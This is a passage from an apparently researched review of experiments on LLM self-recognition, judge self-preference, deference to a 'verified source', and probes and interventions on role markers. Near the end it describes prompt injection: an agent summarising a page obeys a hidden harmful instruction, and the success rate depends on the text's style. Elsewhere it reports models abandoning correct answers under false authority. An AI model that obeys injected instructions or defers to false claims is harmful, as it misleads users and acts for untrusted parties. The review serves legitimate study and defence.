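A model can also return to its usual answer without flagging anything. With an inserted earlier turn, Opus 4.5 did this in 28% of trials, and in only 4% did it flag the turn but keep the inserted answer. Rephrasing had essentially no effect on whether models returned to their usual answer, but the content did affect it. This is expected, because a model with a stable preference has reason to return to it whoever wrote the previous turn.

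Results from realistic agent work are harder to interpret. Some models, notably GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models, were more likely to identify a coding session as their own if it had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 classified nearly all the sessions as not its own, including most of the successful ones it had produced. In one set of transcripts, the testing software had added hidden tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and removing them changed how often models identified the text as their own.

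Wang and colleagues also replaced single assistant turns in ordinary conversations and tested 14 models. Opus 4.6 was best at detecting the replacements, with an AUROC of 0.80. But when asked only to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replaced turn, and only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did. A grading prompt doesn't include a question about authorship either, so tests with a direct question may overstate how often a judge identifies the author while grading. Authorship could still affect a judge's grade even if the judge doesn't mention it.

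### Reactions to a model's own text

A model's uncertainty about the next token can reveal a reaction that its words don't. If $p_v$ is the probability it gives token $v$, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then measured each model's entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, as it read all five sets of answers in the assistant's turn. Entropy is zero when a model is certain of the next token and 0.69 nats when it gives two tokens equal probability. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. The gap between a model's own answers and the others was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. All of these models were much less capable than the leading models.

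The effect comes from *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. G. and Lindsey tested four checkpoints of the open model OLMo-3 32B. The base model showed no more certainty on its own text than on other models' text. After training on example answers, the model showed more certainty on its own text, but only in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between answers extended this difference to text in the user's turn and text with no chat format, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks widened it.

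This may not amount to recognition. Post-training narrows the range of what a model would write, and another model's answer is more likely to fall outside that range. The model could therefore become less certain without representing the text as someone else's.

G. and Lindsey traced part of the reaction to surprise. The surprise of a token is $S = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model had given it, and $H$ is the surprise the model should expect on average. They added one token to a fixed context and measured the new entropy $H'$:

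$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

A token that was more surprising than expected made the model less certain about what came next, and this sensitivity, $a$, was similar in chats and on web text. But $\beta$ was near zero on web text and strongly negative in chats, so in chats the model grew more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected. Entropy rose when the experimenters strengthened the network's internal signal for high surprise and fell when they strengthened its signal for low surprise.

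What a model planned to write also affects how it responds to text in its own answer. When asked to "think of a food", the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B chose the same few foods much more often than the base version did. When G. and Lindsey began the chat version's answer with "Haggis is", its entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the same words followed a request to describe haggis. They found the same pattern in all eight subjects they tried, and the reverse in the base model.

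Llama could also report such a prefill when asked. To find out how, G. and Lindsey changed what the network had stored about the user's message. As a transformer reads, it stores a record for each token and uses it when processing later tokens. After Llama had finished an answer with the inserted "Haggis is", they replaced its record of "think of a food" with the record of "describe haggis". In the five subjects they tested this way, the probability that Llama would report a prefill fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four subjects and 0.16 in the fifth. The reverse change made Llama report that answers it had chosen itself were prefilled.

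The part of the replacement along the network's surprise signals had no effect on the verdict, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. Llama's drop in entropy on its own text therefore seems to depend on different mechanisms from its stated verdict about a prefill.

### Style, surprise or memory

A model might recognise its own writing because it has learned its own style from examples, as it learns a famous novelist's. It might instead detect that the wording matches what it would have predicted, or compare the text with an answer it had been preparing.

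Familiarity with a model's style, learned from examples, best explains the single-text results. Another model that has seen enough examples should identify the text as well as the model that wrote it, and Argon identified Opus 5.5's company more often than Opus 5.5 did. If models recognised their own text by the high probability they assign to its wording, Opus 5.5 should have had an advantage, because no other model shares its exact probabilities.

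Surprise doesn't fully explain self-recognition in smaller models either. Llama 3.1 70B predicts famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence very easily, yet G. found that it almost never claimed to have written them. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that Ministral 3 8B tends to find people's news summaries less surprising than its own. Relative surprise is a better predictor. Across 22 personas, Llama claimed a text less often the more its uncertainty as the default assistant exceeded its uncertainty in the persona that wrote it (a correlation of −0.81). But an odd style would also widen that gap, so either surprise or style could explain the correlation.

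Memory can help a model recognise its own writing only within the original conversation. Even there, the model keeps no separate record of having written something. Given the same preceding text, a transformer computes the same internal states for a word whether it produced the word or a developer inserted it. But it can have an earlier plan that the text fails to match, and Lindsey's work on introspection suggests that models check what they produced against what they had intended.

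The haggis experiment fits this account but doesn't prove it. Replacing the record of the user's message changes the model's plan, but it also changes the question the model treats as the one it answered. Even a reader with no plan would find an essay on pizza out of place after a request to describe haggis. Better evidence for a plan is that, before any replacement, Llama flagged haggis as an answer to "think of a food", even though haggis is a good answer to that prompt. But Llama may have inferred afterwards that it would have been unlikely to choose haggis.

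A sharper test would replace the model's answer with a second answer the same model gave to the same question. The two would match in style and, on average, in surprise, so a model that detected the swap would have to be using its plan for the first answer. Wang and colleagues' basic insertions come close, because the tested model wrote them, but under instructions to defend an assigned option. Moving the text to a fresh conversation instead removes the plan and leaves style and surprise, the only cues available to a judge that sees an unlabelled text for the first time.

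## Comparisons of judges when no author is named

A judge that sees two unlabelled answers, one of them its own, may choose its own because of its style. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour its own model's output more than the quality of that output warrants. Self-preference is harder to measure than the effect of a label, because the judge compares two different texts and one may be better. For example, if GPT-4 picks its own summary over a much weaker model's nine times out of ten, the reason may be that its summary is better that often.

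### News summaries and self-recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. They took 1,000 news articles from each of two standard collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail, which include human-written summaries. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised the same articles.

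Each model then saw its own summary beside one by another model or a person. It was asked in one prompt which summary was better, and in another which it had written. Both scores were the probability the model gave to its own summary, averaged over the two possible orders of the pair. The averaging matters because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's choice in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

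If two models agreed perfectly about quality, the probabilities they gave their own summaries against each other's would add up to 1. For example, if GPT-4 gave its own summaries 0.7 against GPT-3.5's, GPT-3.5 would give its own 0.3 against GPT-4's. Panickssery and colleagues found a sum above 1 for every pair of models, so a shared view of quality can't explain the result, but a difference in taste could. A model that has learned to write detailed summaries has probably also learned to value detail, and it would then prefer its own summaries even without knowing who wrote them.

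To test whether self-recognition caused self-preference, the researchers changed how well the models recognised their own writing. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries 73.5% of the time without any training for the task. (Newer models are far better at naming the company behind a text.) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse, but both passed 90% after being trained to pick their own summary from pairs of summaries of 500 articles. Self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition, and training on one collection of articles had the same effect on the other.

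Panickssery and colleagues also trained the models on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or the number of vowels in two texts. These models fell on the same line, which the researchers take as evidence that no side effect of training explains the correlation. They also checked whether training had improved the models' summaries, and found that judges slightly preferred those from before training.

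They acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference. One problem is that the two questions have the same format. A model that has learned from hundreds of examples to pick its own summary out of two may keep picking it when asked which is better. That would produce the linear correlation even if models without this training never use recognition when they judge quality. The models trained on vowel counts don't prove causation either, because any training that changes how a model chooses between two texts could shift both answers together.

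A smaller test with labels gives more direct support. When the experimenters swapped the source names given in the prompt, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labelled as their own on the XSUM articles. The swap had no clear effect on either model with the CNN/DailyMail articles, or on Llama 2 with either set of articles. So telling a model that a text is its own can make the model prefer it, but this doesn't show that a model given no label infers who wrote a text and judges it accordingly.

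### Wrong answers by the judge and by other models

Later studies used questions with known answers, such as maths problems, to separate bias from merit. The overall rate at which a judge picks its own answer can hide a bias even then. Let $A$ be the share of pairs in which the judge's answer really is better, $w$ the rate at which it votes for its own answer in those pairs, and $u$ the rate at which it does so in the others:

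$$\text{votes for itself} - A = (1-A)\,u - A\,(1-w)$$

Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 80% of pairs, and the judge votes for it 90% of the time when it is better and 50% of the time when it is worse. The judge then votes for itself in 82% of pairs, only 2 points too many, even though it picks its own answer in half of the pairs where that answer is worse. Researchers have therefore concentrated on $u$, the judge's votes for its own answers when they are worse.

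But the questions a judge got wrong are mostly ones it finds hard. A judge that can't solve a problem is also likely to have trouble telling a right solution from a wrong one, and may just guess. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that a judge that guesses will vote for its own wrong answer half the time, even if it has no bias towards itself.

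Their remedy is to replace only the judge's wrong answer. The judge, the question and the better rival answer all stay the same, but a wrong answer from another model takes the place of the judge's own. Self-preference is then the excess:

$$\text{excess} = P(\text{vote for own wrong answer}) - P(\text{vote for another model's wrong answer})$$

Suppose a judge picks its own wrong answer over the right one 65% of the time, and picks other models' wrong answers to the same questions 62% of the time. The excess for its own answers is 3 points. Comparing the 65% with a coin toss would put the bias at 15 points, but the other 12 come from the judge being bad at judging these questions.

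Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier studies with this baseline, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. The table shows their results averaged over the judges in each test.

| Test | Judges | Votes for own wrong or worse answer | Excess over other models' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 11 | 39.4% | +2.0 points |
| MBPP+ (short programs) | 11 | 32.7% | +4.4 points |
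| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 11 | 49.1% | +6.9 points |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 3 | 35.0% | +11.0 points |
| XSUM and CNN/DailyMail summaries | 2 | 48.3% | −20.7 points |

On MATH500 the effect nearly vanished, and seven of the eleven judges had an excess below zero. Only Qwen2.5 32B and 72B were clearly above zero, at 12.4 and 20.0 points, and those figures come from the 24 and 20 problems that each model, respectively, got wrong. On MMLU, seven of the eleven judges still showed a statistically significant excess, and Llama 3.3 70B's reached 23.3 points.

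The paper's main result is that the baseline accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. This percentage exaggerates the drop in self-preference because it counts every vote for the judge's own wrong answer as self-preference, even though a judge that guessed would pick its own answer half the time. The excess over the baseline, in percentage points, is more useful. On problems with a checkable answer, it is small for most judges and between 10 and 20 points for several of the larger ones.

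It isn't obvious why MMLU should differ from MATH500, since both have right answers. A judge may still favor the answer it gave. If it answered C, it will vote for C whoever wrote it, but not for another model's wrong answer of B, so its preference doesn't depend on authorship. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only rivals that had given the same wrong answer as the judge, and got consistent though noisier results. They suggest instead that training makes models prefer particular ways of arguing a case, which affects their verdicts.

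The summaries row is the most surprising, because it repeats Panickssery and colleagues' own experiment. GPT-4 voted for its own inferior CNN/DailyMail summaries 49% of the time, but for other models' inferior summaries 67% of the time. Taken at face value, this means it was biased against itself. But the matching is much looser here than in maths. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, and the baseline requires only that both summaries lost to the same rival, not that they lost by the same margin. If the other models' summaries lost more narrowly, any competent judge would vote for them more often. The result removes the evidence for self-preference in these two models, but it doesn't show that they are biased against themselves.

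Comparing against the baseline also changes which models look worst. On the programming test, Qwen2.5 72B voted for its own failing programs only 25.8% of the time, one of the lowest rates, but its excess over the baseline was the highest, at 10.3 points. It judged code well in general but was less reliable when the program was its own. An earlier study had recommended asking judges to reason before they vote, but this worked inconsistently and raised the excess in some Qwen models.

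### Answers of equal quality

Most open-ended questions have no answer key, so in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of answers that were about equally good. A fair judge should have no reason to prefer its own answer in such a pair.

Yang and colleagues had twenty models answer 100 questions, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which served only as graders, scored every answer from 0 to 10 for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. The researchers then measured how often each model chose its own answer over an equal one, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that didn't include the model's own answers. They kept only judges that chose the better answer at least 80% of the time when the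 two scores differed by 2.5 points or more, since a judge that picks at random would otherwise appear perfectly fair.

More capable models were not fairer. Self-preference was often unrelated to capability, and in some comparisons the stronger models showed more of it. Roytburg and colleagues found that it also tended to rise with size in the older open models they tested, even after they subtracted their baseline. A developer therefore can't assume that replacing a judge with a better model will remove self-preference.

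The definition of "equal" is the weak point. When GPT-5 and Gemini scored the same answer, their scores differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the largest gap allowed between "equal" answers. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers, chosen as hard cases, into groups of equal quality and agreed with the automatic method on 79.8% of pairs. Many supposedly equal pairs must therefore contain a better answer. If strong models write answers with merits that GPT-5 and Gemini miss, a strong judge may choose its own answer for those merits, and the baseline can't correct for an advantage that only the judge's own answers have. This could explain some of the link with capability.

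Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference without retraining anything. They had the judge compare the two answers on one quality at a time instead of giving a single overall verdict, and the bias fell by 31.5% on average.

### One answer before judges from four families

Another way to control for answer quality is to keep the answer and change the judge. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this for model families. It used a fully crossed panel, in which four judges each compared all six pairs of families on 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. Each judge saw output from another model in its family, but never its own.

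Let $P(j,c)$ be the share of support that judge $j$ gives to candidate family $c$. It has three parts:

$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is the general strength of candidate $c$, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is what judge $j$ adds for that particular candidate. Comparing different judges' support for the same family $f$ removes the candidate's strength and, with four families, gives $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$. The more obvious measure of favouritism compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three. This gives $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$, which includes $b_f$, so a family that writes good answers will seem to have a biased judge.

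| Candidate family | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Same-family lift, in points | Lift by the naive method, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The Qwen and Yi judges favour their relatives equally, but the naive method makes Qwen look by far the most biased and Yi look fair, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four families' and Yi's the worst. Across the four families, the naive figure had a correlation of 0.95 with answer quality.

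Adding human verdicts to the statistical model also left the average lift of 6.7 points from a shared family almost unchanged. Two graduate researchers, who didn't know which model had written each text, agreed on a verdict for 266 of 400 pairs. That agreement was only moderate, so they could still have missed small differences in quality.

Most of the effect may come from familiarity. The judges were much better at predicting text from models in their own family, giving a typical word or part of a word about twice the probability it got in text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues took this predictability into account, the effect of a shared family shrank by 61%. They describe this as an association rather than a cause, since related models also resemble one another in other ways. Still, familiarity could produce such an effect without a judge identifying the author.

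The same judges were even more sensitive to position. In 55.4% of pairs, swapping the order of the two answers changed the winner. Random choices would change the winner only half the time, so these judges were systematically following the order. Awuni and colleagues scored each pair whose winner changed as a tie, which removes the position effect but also discards any family preference in more than half of the data. The 6.7-point lift must therefore come entirely from the pairs with a stable verdict, and among those alone it would be roughly 15 points.

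Neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a widely used leaderboard, typically differed by about one point. Choosing a judge from one contender's family could have a larger effect than that. In the experiment, the choice of judges changed 18.5% of pairwise results compared with a panel balanced across families.

Judges don't always strongly favour models from their own family. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) gave the same stories to judges trained to have different characters, meaning different dispositions and values. A judge's character affected its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories by models with their own character or from their own family. They were also no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from their own family. Garg was concerned with oversight, where the best monitor for a model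 may be a closely related model with the same blind spots. The result suggests that a developer who picks such a monitor should worry less about favouritism than about its general standards, which affect its scores for every model.

### AI-written descriptions against human ones

Models may also favour AI writing in general. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, pairs of unlabelled descriptions and asked which item they would recommend. In each pair, a person had written one description and a language model had written the other. The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films.

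This design reduces the quality problem because both descriptions in a pair were of the same item. A shopping assistant choosing between two advertisements for one product has no good reason to think the better-written one comes with a better product. For the product test, a model reduced the human description to a list of features, and the AI description was based on that list, so the two contained much the same facts.

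Better writing could still be a sign of, for example, a careful seller. Laurito and colleagues therefore showed the same pairs to people and counted the models' preference as bias only to the extent that it was stronger than people's.

| Items | AI author | People chose the AI description | Models chose the AI description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
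| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The gap for products is very large, and people and models disagree outright, since people mostly preferred the human advertisement. The gaps for papers and films are much smaller, and there is none for GPT-3.5's film summaries. The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, so the smaller gaps could easily change with a different group.

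Position effects probably hide part of the models' preference for AI text. Suppose a model picks whatever comes first 80% of the time, and picks the AI description in 90% of the remaining cases. If each pair is shown in both orders, half of those first items are AI text, so the model chooses AI text 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose the first film in 73% of comparisons, so its real preference may be stronger than the figure in the table.

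The researchers treat people's preferences as an upper limit on the preference that good prose could justify, but a model may detect useful details that a bored rater skips. They also can't tell whether the models favored AI prose or penalized something in human prose, such as signs of the writer's class or nationality. Either way, people who write without AI help would be at a disadvantage. Hiring raises the same concern. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) studied models used by both applicants and employers. According to the University of Maryland (2026), they found that a model screening applicants may systematically prefer résumés it wrote itself.

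### Why labels and style can pull in opposite directions

These results are compatible with the experiments in which models marked a text down when a label said an AI had written it. A judge can favor the style of AI text and still lower its score when the text is labeled as AI-written.

Haverals and Martin's literary experiment allows a rough comparison of the two influences, because it had both labelled and unlabelled trials. Let $t$ be the advantage that the AI passage has from its wording alone, for whatever reason, and let $g$ again be the value of the human label over the AI label. The earlier formula for the choice between two passages becomes:

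$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{no labels}) = \Phi(t/\sigma), \qquad P(\text{AI} \mid \text{true labels}) = \Phi\big((t-g)/\sigma\big)$$

In the version with 14 models as writers and judges, the judges chose the AI passage 54.5% of the time without labels and 39.9% of the time with true ones. This puts $t$ at about $0.11\,\sigma$ and $g$ at about $0.37\,\sigma$, so the label had roughly three times the effect of the wording and reversed the overall preference. By the same formula, a label effect of this size would reduce the models' preference for GPT-4's product descriptions from 89% to about 80%, and for GPT-3.5's from 66% to about 52%, without reversing either. Some labels have much weaker effects. Popov's filenames moved scores by only about a tenth of a point.

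Predictability and authorship labels probably also affect scores in different ways. A judge may score predictable text highly simply because it is easy to process, without any assumption about who wrote it. A label makes the model draw on what it has learned about how people regard AI writing, including the common complaint that it is formulaic. Haverals and Martin's judges gave such reasons once they saw the label.

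A judge that recognizes AI prose might treat it as if it were labelled AI-written. Laurito and colleagues used judges from 2023 and 2024, when models were poor at telling AI text from human text. The best current models can tell them apart almost perfectly when asked. If they also do this unasked while grading, the penalty for AI authorship could apply to unlabelled text and cancel some of the preference for AI style. A simple way to check would be to repeat the product test with current judges and ask them afterwards who wrote each description.

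## Experiments inside the network

A judge that prefers text in its own style may have identified the author, or it may simply find the wording predictable. Researchers can't tell which from its answers alone. When a model's weights are public, they can also examine and alter the computation between the prompt and the answer.

### Reading and editing a model's internal state

At each layer, the network computes a long list of numbers for every token. This list, $h$, is the token's *activation*, and it depends on both the token and the text before it.

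A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from activations, for example whether the prompt cites a source. Training on labelled examples gives it a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$:

$$P(\text{property} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

An *intervention* changes the activation while the model runs. Researchers often average the activations for prompts that have the property, subtract the average for prompts that don't, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a *direction*, $v$. They can then remove the part of an activation that lies along $v$, or add more of it in an amount $\alpha$:

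$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

If $h$ is (3, 4) and $v$ is (1, 0), removal gives (0, 4), and addition with an $\alpha$ of 2 gives (5, 4). Real activations have thousands of entries.

A probe can show that information is present in the network, but not that the model uses it. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of conflicting instructions and used probes on its activations to predict which one it would follow (AUROC above 0.89). Zeng then added a direction to the activations that was meant to make the model obey the system message. In a test question about China's capital, the answers got shorter whether the system message or the user had asked for brevity, so the direction did not control whose instruction won.

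An intervention changes one part of the network's internal state while keeping the prompt the same. If the answer changes, that part can influence the answer. This conclusion needs controls, because a large enough edit in any direction will disrupt a network. Random edits of the same size should have little effect, and the model should still be able to do unrelated tasks. Removing something from the internal state is better evidence about ordinary behaviour than adding something, because additions can produce internal states that no prompt would.

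### A note from a verified source

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) tested the behaviour of eight models and intervened in the open ones. The models answered trivia questions with two possible answers each, then saw the same questions with a note saying that, according to "the verified source", the wrong answer was correct.

| Model | Wrong answers with no note | Right answers abandoned after the note |
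|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

Gemini is the clear exception, although the researchers' software could extract an answer from only 77% of its responses.

The note's wording mattered more than its presence. Gemma 4 gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time when the wording was hedged ("one source suggests"), 21% when the answer was described as strongly suggested, and 67% when the note cited a verified source.

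Some of these changes may be reasonable. OLMo 3.1 got 53.2% of the questions wrong with no note, which is no better than a coin toss, so many of its right answers must have been guesses. It should switch from a guess to the answer of any source that does better than chance. Grok 4.20 got about 91% of the questions right without a note, so switching would be reasonable only if the source were right more than nine times in ten.

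Kumar and Chopra also had the user, a self-described domain expert, say they were "pretty sure" of the same wrong answers. The source raised Grok's error rate by 79.6 points, and the user by 0.8. The changes were +34.5 and −3.1 points for GPT-5.4, and +79.3 and +20.8 for GPT-OSS. The gap was smaller in Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3.1, where the user's claim had 85% and 75% of the source's effect. The comparison favours the source, though, because "verified" is more confident than "pretty sure", and the two claims also appeared in different places in the prompt.

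### Removing the source direction or the user direction

For the open models, Kumar and Chopra fitted a source direction from the difference between prompts with the wrong-source note and prompts with no note. They fitted a user direction the same way. As a control, they used an assistant direction, which distinguishes the model's usual persona from other characters it can play. They then removed one direction at a time and measured how often the model still gave the endorsed wrong answer. The table shows the change in percentage points.

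| Model | Direction removed | Source endorses the wrong answer | User endorses the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| | Assistant | 0.0 | −0.4 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| | Assistant | +0.2 | +1.6 |
| OLMo 3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |
| | Assistant | −0.7 | +2.7 |

In all three models, removing a direction affected the matching kind of prompt more than the other kind. GPT-OSS followed the user only about a third of the time before the removal, so the 16-point drop roughly halved its agreement.

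The separation is less clean in OLMo 3.1, where removing the source direction lowered agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did. In a fourth model, OLMo 2, removing the assistant direction lowered agreement with the source by 70 points, as much as removing the source direction did, so Kumar and Chopra draw no causal conclusion from that model.

The difference in effects is surprising because the source and user directions are nearly the same. In GPT-OSS they are less than six degrees apart (a cosine of 0.995), yet removing one cut agreement with the source by 77.5 points, while removing the other cut it by 9.4. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both directions mostly represent that somebody has endorsed an answer, and that the small remaining difference between them produces the separate effects. They did not test this by isolating the shared part.

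A second intervention avoids some of the problems with wording. The prompt introduced the speaker as either "a verified expert source" or "the user", then quoted an identical claim. The researchers used 800 prompts to compute how the activations differed between the two introductions, and removed the part that both had in common. Adding the remainder to the activations on new prompts, to push them from source towards user, lowered agreement with the wrong answer by 11.0 points in Qwen3.5, 30.5 in GPT-OSS and 19.4 in OLMo 3.1. This closed 55 to 61% of the gap between source and user. Pushing the other way raised agreement by similar amounts.

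In all three models, the quoted version shrank the gap between source and user to 57.8% of its size under a more direct wording. Models from three developers rarely agree so closely, so somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures.

The interventions are good evidence that these models process some endorsements differently from others, and that a fix aimed at deference to users can leave deference to sources largely in place. But they don't show that the difference depends on who is speaking, because the source was a verified expert and the user, in the quoted version, had no credentials. Expert labels alone changed answers in earlier experiments, so the "source" direction may instead represent credentials. Testing a verified user and an unverified source would separate the two explanations.

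The results also don't show that the two kinds of deference are independent. When Shapira and colleagues disabled certain weights, both kinds were affected, which is consistent with a large shared component. Kumar and Chopra found similar evidence in conversations where a user repeats a false premise over five rounds. When they added a direction fitted only on endorsements by sources, the share of conversations in which the model gave in rose from 39% to 91% in GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% in Qwen3.5. But in one GPT-OSS conversation shown in their paper, the altered model got stuck repeating itself, so some of the responses counted as giving in may have been malfunctions.

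### Style against the role marker

The message role is also supposed to tell a model where a text comes from. Ye and colleagues built probes to measure which role a text appears to have inside the network. They couldn't train these on ordinary conversations, where text in the user's turn also sounds like a user. They therefore took passages of general web text and put each one inside five different markers: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's private reasoning. Since the words were identical every time, the probe could learn only what the markers did to the activations. For each token $t$, the probe then gives a score such as

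$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid h_t)$$

with matching scores for the other roles.

In the first test, GPT-OSS 20B read three versions of a short conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct markers, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average score of 85% for the reasoning role. The score was 83% with no markers and 85% when the researchers put the whole conversation inside a user marker. In that version, the reasoning scored only 2% for the user role.

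The researchers then put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside a tool marker, as if the text had come from a web page.

| Model | User score, user marker | User score, tool marker | Tool score, tool marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

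If the marker alone determined which role the probe detects, the middle column would be near zero. Ye and colleagues conclude that style and markers affect the same internal signal, and that style affects it more. But the probe can't show that the model no longer represents the marker, because it measures which role an activation most resembles, and the network could record the marker somewhere the probe gives little weight.

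Position had a similar effect on system text in GPT-OSS 20B. Unmarked text at the start of the input scored close to 100% as system text, while a real system message placed 100 tokens in scored about 5%.

The security problem is *prompt injection*, in which a model follows instructions contained in text from an untrusted source, such as a web page. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which an agent was asked to summarise a page containing a hidden harmful instruction. The instruction stayed the same, but the text around it varied, and so did the instruction's user score. The agent obeyed 2% of the time when the score was in the lowest band and 70% when it was in the highest. Merely stating that the text came from the user could raise the score, so an attribution label can have some of the same effect as a role marker. Developers therefore can't rely on the tool marker alone to keep an agent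 from obeying instructions in a web page. Limiting what the agent can do is safer, because the limits hold however the model interprets the text.

This correlation doesn't prove that the internal role signal causes the obedience. Ye and colleagues came closer to a causal test by rewriting one kind of attack in a different style while keeping its argument. The attack's success rate fell from 61% to 10%. But they changed the text rather than the activations, so the new style could have lowered the success rate in some way other than through the role signal.

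In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) adapted the role probe to two newer open models and used it to measure how system-like the untrusted text appeared. The score distinguished successful attacks from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.82 in Qwen3.6 and 0.80 in Gemma 4, and failed attacks from harmless text with 0.63 and 0.76. A measure of how far the model's attention had moved from its original task did better on the successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89. Either role confusion is only part of why an attack works, or the probe measures it imperfectly.

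### The marker on neutral text

The marker can matter a great deal when the style of a text gives no hint of its author. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* placed bland descriptions, with no "I" or "you", in different turns. Seven of the 25 models could identify the text in the assistant's turn as their own, and all seven had the internal signal that distinguishes a model's own messages. Six others had the signal but couldn't identify the text as theirs, which is another case of information that a researcher can read but the model doesn't use.

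The experimenters then edited the signal in six of the seven models. At each layer, they found the eight directions along which a message in the assistant's turn differed most from the same message in the user's turn, and swapped in the values from the user's version. The models then claimed their own message at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made them more likely to claim the user's message, though only slightly in some models. Similar edits along random directions had much less effect, and the models could still report the last number in the message.

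Another test used a number-guessing game instead of asking the model who wrote a text. In the game, a message said that its writer had chosen the secret number. If the model was the supposed writer, it should wait for a guess; otherwise, it should make one. Not every model could play, but in those that could, the same edits shifted which role the model took.

Both these experiments and Ye and colleagues' used GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, so a difference in models can't fully explain the different results. The results are also compatible, because Ye and colleagues could train their probes only if the markers had some effect on how the model represented neutral text. A model seems to combine the marker with the style, and in conversational text the style is strong enough to outweigh the marker.

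### Open models, narrow prompts and side effects

Outside researchers can run these interventions only on open models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the one model that ignored the verified source, is closed, so they can't look for what makes it different.

The directions also come from a narrow set of prompts. When Kumar and Chopra moved the endorsement from a note to a retrieved document, removing the source direction lowered agreement by 22 to 31 points, compared with 57 to 70 for the note, though the models also followed the document less often to begin with. In Gemma 4, the fitted direction tracked how strongly the note was worded, but changing it had almost no effect on the answer. The effect of removing a direction also depends on the layer. Removing almost the same direction from GPT-OSS cut wrong answers from 60% to 44% at one layer and from 57% to 5% two layers later.

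Work on sycophancy has met the same difficulty. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no usable linear direction for capitulation in the two models it tested. It reports that *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) could read sycophancy from several parts of a network but steer it only through a few components in the middle layers.

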